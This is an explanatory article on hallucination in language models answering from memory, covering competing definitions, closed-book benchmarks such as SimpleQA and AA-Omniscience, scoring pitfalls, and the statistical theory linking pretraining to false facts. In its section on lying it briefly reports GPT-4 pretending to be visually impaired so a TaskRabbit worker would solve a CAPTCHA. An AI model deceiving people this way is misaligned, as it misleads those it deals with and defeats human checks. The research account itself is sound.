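# Hallucination in language models answering from memory: what it is, why it happens and where it occurs

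## What is a hallucination when a model answers from memory?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that such a program presents as fact. Hallucinations are easiest to see when the model has nothing to consult. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for a day and month only "if you know". In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

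*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a year and a plausible title for a computer science thesis. Every title and year was wrong, but nothing in the wording would have made a reader who didn't already know the answers suspicious.

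### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model produces a wrong date in the same way as a right one, because no step looks the date up or checks it. If the model spreads its probability over many days of the year, the randomness can produce three different dates when the same question is asked three times.

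The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. Developers set them in two stages. During pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in a very large body of text. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research for general readers, points out that no label marks a sentence in that text as true or false; the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant, and often to reduce false answers.

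Parametric memory is the factual information that all this training leaves in the parameters. Researchers can't read it as a list of facts, so they mostly infer its contents from a model's answers to closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search, documents or other tools. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas and colleagues (2025) found that models with tools answered their 1,000 short factual questions almost perfectly, while the same questions remained hard for models working from memory. Many closed-book questions, including the birthday question, are also open-ended, meaning that the model answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list of options.

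A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". The words "if you know" in the birthday prompt invited abstention.

Calibration means agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated model is right about 80% of the time on answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration describes many answers taken together, so a well-calibrated model can still get a particular birthday wrong.

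### Errors that resemble hallucination from memory

Several other failures also produce fluent false text, and some researchers apply the same word to them.

Some hallucinations contradict a document the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that summarizes a news article and says a company exceeded analysts' expectations when the article reported that it missed them. The model had the correct information in front of it, so the error was not a failure of memory.

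*Miscounting letters.* Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but there is only one. The question requires inspecting a word rather than recalling a fact, and the model receives that word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K), not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably.

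*Outdated knowledge.* A model whose training text ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That was true when the training text ended, but it has been false since the Paris Games of 2024. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives this example.

*Repeating a common misconception.* A model might answer that people use only a tenth of their brains because it has accurately learned a false claim that many people have written. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as simply misinformed.

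*Lying.* *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that departs from what the model believes and is intended to be accepted as true. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward a falsehood. The paper cites an example from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be visually impaired so that a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The false claim did not come from a gap in the model's memory.

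A closed-book test of facts excludes some of these errors by design, because it supplies no document to contradict and need not ask about spelling. Test writers can also avoid most outdated answers by choosing questions whose answers do not change. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that much later work builds on. Misconceptions are harder to keep out. A grader with an answer key marks both a popular myth and an invented date as wrong, although the two have different causes. A grader also cannot recognize a lie from one answer. Ren and colleagues had to compare a model's answers under pressure with its answers without it.

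### Competing definitions

According to Liu and colleagues, researchers first used "hallucination" for machine translations that had nothing to do with the sentence being translated. In work on summarization, it came to cover any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) gave the standard definition at the time as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Researchers also distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. A closed-book question comes with no source, so researchers had to choose something else to compare the answer with, and they have made different choices.

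The most common standard for judging an answer is the real world. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and so does OpenAI's summary. Liu and colleagues include this definition in a broader scheme, where an evaluator must specify a "reference world" that determines what is true. This is the source document for a summary and the real world for a closed-book question. A model that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is therefore hallucinating, because Jon Fosse won. The scheme's weakness is that its formal test requires only a false claim, while Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases in which a model is uncertain and training has rewarded it for sounding sure. The invented birthdays may be such a case, but an evaluator cannot tell from the output alone.

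Bang and colleagues compare the answer with the model's training data instead. They treat truth about the world as a separate matter, "factuality", which has to be judged against an outside authority that may be hard to define or open to dispute. A model hallucinates when its answer is inconsistent with either its training text or the input it was given, and a closed-book question leaves only the training text to compare with. Their example is a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist. A model that describes the store's collection of novels cannot have drawn the description from its training text. The outdated Tokyo answer is false but not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction has some practical appeal, since a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, whereas an outdated model needs new facts. But outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so Bang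 and colleagues ask about things in Wikipedia, which they assume most developers include, and about things they have invented. The problem remains for ordinary closed-book tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that nobody has generally established that the answers to SimpleQA's questions were in a given model's training data.

A third group counts wrong information as a hallucination only if the model states it too confidently. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the word for wrong information delivered "without appropriate qualification". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for the same restriction because an expression of doubt warns the reader to check. However, when they audited papers with "hallucination" in the title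 from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, they found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

The Olympics question shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose someone asks in 2025 where the latest Summer Games took place, and the model's training text ends in September 2023.

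| Answer | False against the world | Unsupported by training data | Confidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo." | hallucination | not a hallucination | hallucination |
| "Probably Tokyo, but there may have been Games since." | hallucination | not a hallucination | not a hallucination |

The birthday question leaves less room for disagreement. An unhedged answer of "15 June" is false and confident, and it is also unsupported unless a page in the training text gave that date. Kalai and colleagues note that their theoretical results also hold under the training-data definition, because they assume that the training text contains only true statements, which cannot support a false answer. For most closed-book work, then, the practical test is whether the answer is factually false, since checking this requires an answer key but no access to the training data. How to treat a false answer that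 comes with a warning remains unsettled.

### The dispute over the word

Ji and colleagues explained that the field borrowed the term from psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, because hallucinated text likewise reads as though it had a basis in fact. Many have found the comparison misleading. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experience and so cannot misperceive anything, and that the word hints that models are conscious, for which there is no evidence. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect details without recognizing them as incorrect, as some people with dementia or brain injury do, though they concede that it is less familiar and less evocative. *Confabulation* (2024) reports two further arguments for the term: it carries less stigma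 for people with mental illness, and it does not suggest an intent to deceive.

Psychiatric researchers still make a good, though limited, case for "confabulation". De Boer and colleagues use it for language models and keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke, since that software has an input to misread. They add that language models resemble people who confabulate in behavior, filling gaps with something coherent, but not in the underlying mechanism. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a philosophical objection to "hallucination", which is that a language model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive it. The objection also applies to "confabulation", since patients who confabulate typically believe what they are saying. Other researchers prefer nonclinical terms. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions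 and alternatives, favors "fact fabrication", and Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". To some people, though, "fabrication" implies intent, which "confabulation" was meant to avoid.

The term "confabulation" also has conflicting technical meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite case, in which the model neither answers correctly nor admits doubt under any rewording, instruction or sampling setting they try.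 If some variation does produce the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after people's tendency to reply "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Under their definitions, the Sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, not a confabulation.

Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace the term "hallucination" now. Usage supports their view, since Kim and colleagues keep it as the general term despite the distinctions they draw.

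### Sorting the answers to one question

To count hallucinations, a grader has to put every response into a category. Wei and colleagues use "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and illustrate them with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. A response is correct if it names Wout Weghorst and contradicts nothing in the reference answer. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and so does advice to look the match up online.

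Some responses are partly correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a test of knowledge across many fields, has a separate grade for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. For example, a SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which an album was certified gold. The correct answer is 23 October 2018, so "October 2018" would fit that grade. In tests without such a grade, partial answers fall into one of the other categories, depending on how they are worded. Under the rules of Haas and colleagues, a model that names only Malia when asked for Barack Obama's children is graded wrong. If it names Malia and adds that it is unsure about the other child, it is graded as not attempting the question.

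Graders disagree most over wrong answers that are hedged. Wei and colleagues mark a contradiction of the reference answer as incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". Haas and colleagues keep that rule, so a reply that Obama's child may be named James is wrong however heavily it is hedged. A reply that lists several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted, which stops a model from earning credit by listing guesses. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) sort responses into abstentions, hedges, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong ones, and count both abstentions and hedges as restraint. Yona and colleagues would call a hedged error a hypothesis, not a hallucination.

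The wrong answers counted on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified therefore include some that came with a warning. Both tests mark a wrong name as incorrect even when the answer expresses doubt about it, and a model can avoid that grade only by not committing to a name.

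## How is hallucination measured, and where do current models stand?

A closed-book test of hallucination consists of questions, a reference answer for each, and a grader that compares a model's responses with the references. OpenAI published one such test, SimpleQA, in 2024, and researchers at Google published a corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, in 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, released another test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The company adds new models to a public results page as they come out.

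### Writing the questions

A question for such a test needs one short answer that anyone with the right source could check. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had one person write each question and its answer, and a second person answer it without seeing the first answer. They kept the question only if the two answers agreed. To keep the test hard, they also required that OpenAI's models get each question wrong in at least one of four responses. The most accurate model they tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 43% of the questions correctly.

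Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and too many questions on some topics. They corrected or removed these and kept 1,000 questions. In their 2025 tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 55.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly and the percentage of attempted questions that it answers correctly. A model therefore scores somewhat higher if it declines a question than if it answers it wrongly.

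Writing questions by hand is slow, so Artificial Analysis automated the work. *AA-Omniscience* describes how a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases fit, so the program narrowed the question to a 2020 Privy Council case. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on one particular page and not on knowledge of the subject. The developers also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was difficult.

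The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The developers chose fields that together account for 44% of US wages, to avoid the trivia common in earlier tests.

### Grading the answers

The prompt in AA-Omniscience names the topic, asks for only the answer, and tells the model that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly. The test therefore measures how models behave when the prompt explicitly invites them to abstain. Most people don't include such an invitation when they ask a chatbot a question.

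Thousands of free-form answers are too many for people to grade, so another language model grades them. It is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and labels the response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

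The developers picked Gemini 2.5 Flash as the original grader because its labels matched human grading better than those of the three other models they tried. For the current version, Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

### From labels to scores

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. AA-Omniscience reports three figures:

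- Accuracy = 100 × *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = 100 × *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy and the net score divide by all the questions, but the hallucination rate divides only by the questions the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. People often misread it as the share of a model's answers that are false, which is usually much smaller for a strong model.

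In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page listed the current leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It gave partial answers or abstained on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, was therefore about 57% (12 out of 21), though the true rate could be several points higher or lower because the calculation starts from rounded figures. Among the questions it answered either rightly or wrongly, only about 13% of its answers were wrong.

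By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on the same page. Its accuracy is probably no higher than about 50%. Argon was among the models tested when the current version of the test came out in October 2026, and the highest net score was 48. A model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate answers 2% of the questions wrongly and scores 48, so with higher accuracy Argon would have scored above that maximum.

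On 100 typical questions from the test, Fable 5.2 would give about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while Argon would give at most about 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Because Fable 5.2 would give roughly 29 more right answers but also 10 more wrong ones, Argon would be the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The net score weights the harm and the good equally.

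### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the page, 8%, though its name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small cannot hold much specialist knowledge, but it can still achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. If a model answers 2 of 100 questions correctly and 8 wrongly, and declines the other 90, its hallucination rate is 8 out of 98, or about 8%, even though four in five of its answers were false. Its net score would be −6.

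The denominator can also change which of two models looks worse. The table below uses results from the original version of AA-Omniscience. Accuracy, the hallucination rate and the last three net scores come from Artificial Analysis; the other figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Model and date of results | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
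|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 50% | 8% | 15% | 13% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 51% | 23% | 43 |

A model's hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows what the wrong answers were divided by, and rates from different tests can't be compared if the tests divide by different things. GPT-5's hallucination rate is three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, but Haiku was wrong slightly more often when it gave an answer (58% of the time), because it had much less factual knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was almost twice Haiku's, but a far smaller share of its answers were false.

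The net score avoids some of these problems, since a model can't get a high score without knowing many answers. But, as *AA-Omniscience* acknowledges, a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. Even the one of those models that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

The developers considered halving the penalty for a wrong answer. That choice would affect rankings at the top as well. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were one point apart in September 2026 with the full penalty, but with half the penalty Astra would have led by about 54 to 46. (How such scoring rules affect the way models behave is a separate question.)

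### Progress since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis published its first results, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. Every other model gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had higher accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8 because it guessed less often on questions it could not answer correctly.

Ten months later, the best models scored above 40 on the same version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the results for 30 September, when GPT-6 Astra had 43 and both Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 42. Compared with Claude 4.1 Opus, Astra gained mostly by knowing more, with 27 more correct answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Argon gained mostly by giving fewer wrong answers, with about 23 fewer wrong and 14 more correct. Its accuracy was 5 points lower than that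 of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 on 27 October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed the questions that had become too easy to separate models, along with the 600 it had already made public, added new ones, and rewrote others that were ambiguous or contained errors. The best score has risen quickly since then:

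- On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was in first place with a net score of 48.
- A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead.
- By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places with scores of 67, 65 and 64. These are results for one model at different settings for thinking, the text that a model generates for itself before its final answer. Its accuracy at these settings was 79%, 78% and 77%.

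In December, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. No model led on both measures. The first results had shown a similar split among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The larger ones were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Scores from the two versions of the test are not comparable, so the rise from 43 in September to 67 in December does not measure progress. Models scored 2 points lower on average on version 1.1, but the median difference was only 0.6, so a few models lost much more than the rest. Hallucination rates could shift too. Argon's was 15% on the original version and 4% on the new one. Removing easy questions cannot explain the drop, because the hallucination rate excludes questions that a model answered correctly. The new and rewritten questions, the change of grader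 or a change in Argon itself might explain it, but the two published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Wrong reference answers and wrong grades

If a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked as hallucinating. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the dataset was faulty. Artificial Analysis also found questions in its original test that needed correcting.

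As models improve, a few faulty questions distort the results more than they did when models were wrong half the time. If 3% of the reference answers in version 1.1 were wrong and Claude Fable 5.2 gave the true answer in each case, a quarter of its apparent errors would be correct answers, and its real hallucination rate would be about 50% instead of 57%.

Graders also make mistakes, and their instructions are sometimes inconsistent. The original instructions for the AA-Omniscience grader include several examples that are hard to reconcile. If the reference answer is 100 million, "100.2 million" counts as correct, but if the reference is 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partially correct because it gives too much detail. A height of 1.75 meters counts as correct when the reference is 1.73, although the instructions require a number to match to the last significant figure. "1.5" counts as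 incorrect when the reference is version 1.5.0 of a programming library because the answer is "correct but incomplete", which is close to the instructions' definition of a partial answer.

The results depend on where graders draw the line between partial and incorrect answers. If a different reading of the rules moved 2 of Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers per hundred questions into the partial category, its net score would rise from 67 to 69 and its hallucination rate would fall from 57% to about 48%.

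A model that writes or grades the questions might also favor other models from the same company. *AA-Omniscience* raises this concern about GPT-5, which wrote and filtered the questions and might have phrased them in ways that suited its own family of models. The early results show little sign of a large advantage, since GPT-5 itself scored well below zero. But an advantage of a few points would be hard to detect without a second set of questions written by a different model.

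### Leaked questions

A model that has trained on a test's questions and answers can score well without knowing much else about the subject. SimpleQA is especially vulnerable to this because OpenAI released all of its questions and answers. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its test questions private and publishes a small set for developers.

For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. These figures show that the public set was a fair sample of the test in October 2026. They offer limited reassurance about memorization, because the company made the comparison when it released the public set, before developers had time to train on it, and had chosen the public questions so that results on the two sets would agree. The figures will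 be more useful as a baseline. If a later model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage is the likely reason.

Keeping the questions private does not fully protect the test either. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions there, though it does not send the answers.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

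All three tests favor questions that were difficult for earlier models. SimpleQA explicitly selected for difficulty, SimpleQA Verified took its questions from SimpleQA, and AA-Omniscience filtered for difficulty when it was first created and again for version 1.1. This keeps the tests useful for ranking models, but makes their error rates a poor guide to how often models get everyday questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.2's 12% of wrong answers, for example, does not imply that it would get 12% of everyday questions wrong. AA-Omniscience is also entirely in English and relies heavily on American and British sources, so its results may not carry over to other languages and countries.

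Choosing questions in this way also makes later models look somewhat better by comparison. Suppose a model's output is partly random, so that it has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It misses about 50, and the test's developers keep only those. Its score on the remaining questions is therefore zero, but if it were asked them again, it would get about 25 right without having learned anything. Models that were not used in the selection get the same benefit. Selection may therefore explain some of the improvement since November 2025. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because accuracy on the original version rose from 39% to 63% and the developers had filtered the questions against several companies' models.

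Small differences between models can also be due to chance. If the 3,000 questions are treated as a random sample of similar questions, Fable 5.2's net score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model answers the same questions, but a lead of one or two points is still weak evidence that one model is more reliable than another.

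## Why does learning from text lead a model to produce false facts?

Models produce false facts partly because they learn from text that contains false statements. But Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining would lead a base model to produce false facts even if every sentence in its training text were true. They published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Its central step is that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid, so a model that would often misjudge validity must also often generate errors.

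### From judging text to generating it

Kalai and colleagues treat a base model as a set of probabilities, one for each plausible piece of text. Their argument doesn't depend on the model producing one token at a time or on how the network is built.

A program that always outputs "I don't know" never makes an error, and neither does one that copies random documents from error-free training text. But both fail at the purpose of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities with which text occurs in general. A model that matched them perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training text. The interesting case is therefore a model that matches them well after training on a finite sample.

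Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in real text. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can do the task without extra training: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The bound is then

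err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that contains an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model misjudges.
- |V| is the number of valid texts. False claims usually far outnumber true ones, so |V|/|E| is small.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real text that does.

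The proof is short. Each error that the model accepts as valid has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 10% of all errors must generate those errors at least 10% of the time. If the model rejects 30% of valid text, then 30% of real text lies below the threshold, and so does about 30% of the model's output, give or take δ. Valid texts can make up only a little of that output, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the Is-It-Valid examples.

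For example, if a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. This is correct for every date except the true one, which makes err_iiv equal to 1/2. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

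The bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot tell whether a sentence about someone who "was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that determines this is too far back. If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Unlike errors about unrecorded birthdays, which no model can work out, this error can be fixed by using a better model.

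### Why ordinary training makes δ small

The bound holds for every base model, but it is uninformative if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ toward zero. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives higher probability to real text. Suppose 40% of real text lies above the threshold but only 30% of the model's output does. Slightly raising all the probabilities above the threshold, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. The loss would fall at a rate equal to δ, which is 0.1 here. So if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and training has reached a point where no small adjustment reduces the loss, δ must be close to zero.

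A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned nothing. Pretraining rules out such a model because its loss would be very high, but pretraining does not push a model to avoid errors by declining to answer. As evidence that real base models are calibrated, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and the post-trained model's did not.

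### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and colleagues use a simplified world of arbitrary facts to predict how often a base model will err. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set and independently of the answers to other questions. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays therefore doesn't help predict the next person's. Text in this world gives either the correct answer, always in the same wording, or "I don't know".

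The singleton rate, *sr*, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, leaving out the "I don't know" responses. If a training set consisted of eight statements of Einstein's birthday and one statement each of two obscure people's birthdays, its singleton rate would be 2 out of 10, or 0.2.

Many singletons in the training text are a sign that many more facts are missing from it. This follows from the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be new as the share of items drawn so far that have appeared only once. The reason is that an item picked at random from the sample would have been new to someone who had drawn only the rest if, and only if, it was a singleton.

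The proof appears in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training text holds no information about a question it never answers, so one can imagine drawing the correct answer only after training has finished. The model's judgments about the possible answers are then no better than coin tosses, and err_iiv on these questions averages 1/2. Doubling this gives an error rate of about 1 whenever a question of this kind calls for an answer. Overall, the model's error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of new answers that were missing from its training text, which the singleton rate estimates. With probability of at least 99%,

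err ≥ *sr* − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 0.2 and the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. The error rate is then at least 0.18, before subtracting δ. With 1 million statements, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the bound weakens to 0.08. With 100,000, the bound falls below zero and gives no information about the error rate. The bound weakens because the singleton rate estimates what is missing less precisely when there is less text, not because the model makes fewer errors.

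Kalai and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error rate of one perfectly calibrated learner, which is about 0.20 in the example with 100 million statements. This learner memorizes every birthday in the training text, including those that appear once, and guesses only about the people who are missing. So the theorem does not imply that models get singletons wrong; it uses singletons to estimate how many facts the text leaves out.

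The 0.18 is also a share of all responses, assuming questions come up as often as they do in the training text, where famous people dominate. A test mostly about obscure people could produce a far higher error rate. For facts repeated many times in the text, such as the capitals of countries, the theorem predicts few errors.

Adding more "I don't know" responses to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as the writers of that text did, and their abstentions reflect what they knew rather than what the model has learned.

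Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their proof assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. The share of a model's statements that are false is then at least roughly the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. A model can learn the rule behind a systematic fact, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

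### Tests of the singleton prediction

The theorem is about an idealized world, so researchers have tested whether the singleton rate matters in actual training. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of about one half is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

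Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. They also tested the other half of the prediction, that a less calibrated model can hallucinate less. Late in the training of the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about those examples and cut its false statements by about 40%, with little change in its accuracy when they prompted it for particular facts. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition made hallucination worse, although repetition at the start reduced false statements by 8 to 10%. These results suggest that hallucination is linked to calibration, but they don't support a general method for preventing it.

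A newer study of larger models, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), found that the link also has a benefit. The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. With more of these singletons, both models correctly proposed more materials that had entered a public database only after the training data was collected. In another test, gpt-oss-20b was evaluated on unseen materials from the same version of the database as its training data, and more singletons made both correct new formulas and false ones more common.

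This makes sense if the model assigns more probability to things it has not encountered. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, almost all such things are false. In chemistry, patterns make some of them plausible. Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate that if each plausible candidate had an even chance of being true, a model should produce one false candidate for every discovery. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration worsened as the singleton rate rose, and the link between singletons and discoveries disappeared.

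These experiments support the direction of the prediction, but they don't test the size of the predicted effect in the pretraining of a large model, where outsiders usually can't count the singletons. Uzunoglu and colleagues also counted combinations of elements rather than individual facts, so their test is looser than Miao and Kearns's.

### Errors copied from the training text

Real training text contains errors. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of false answers, and cite studies of models that reproduced common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and planted medical falsehoods. They give no formula for this effect, but expect it to push error rates above their bound.

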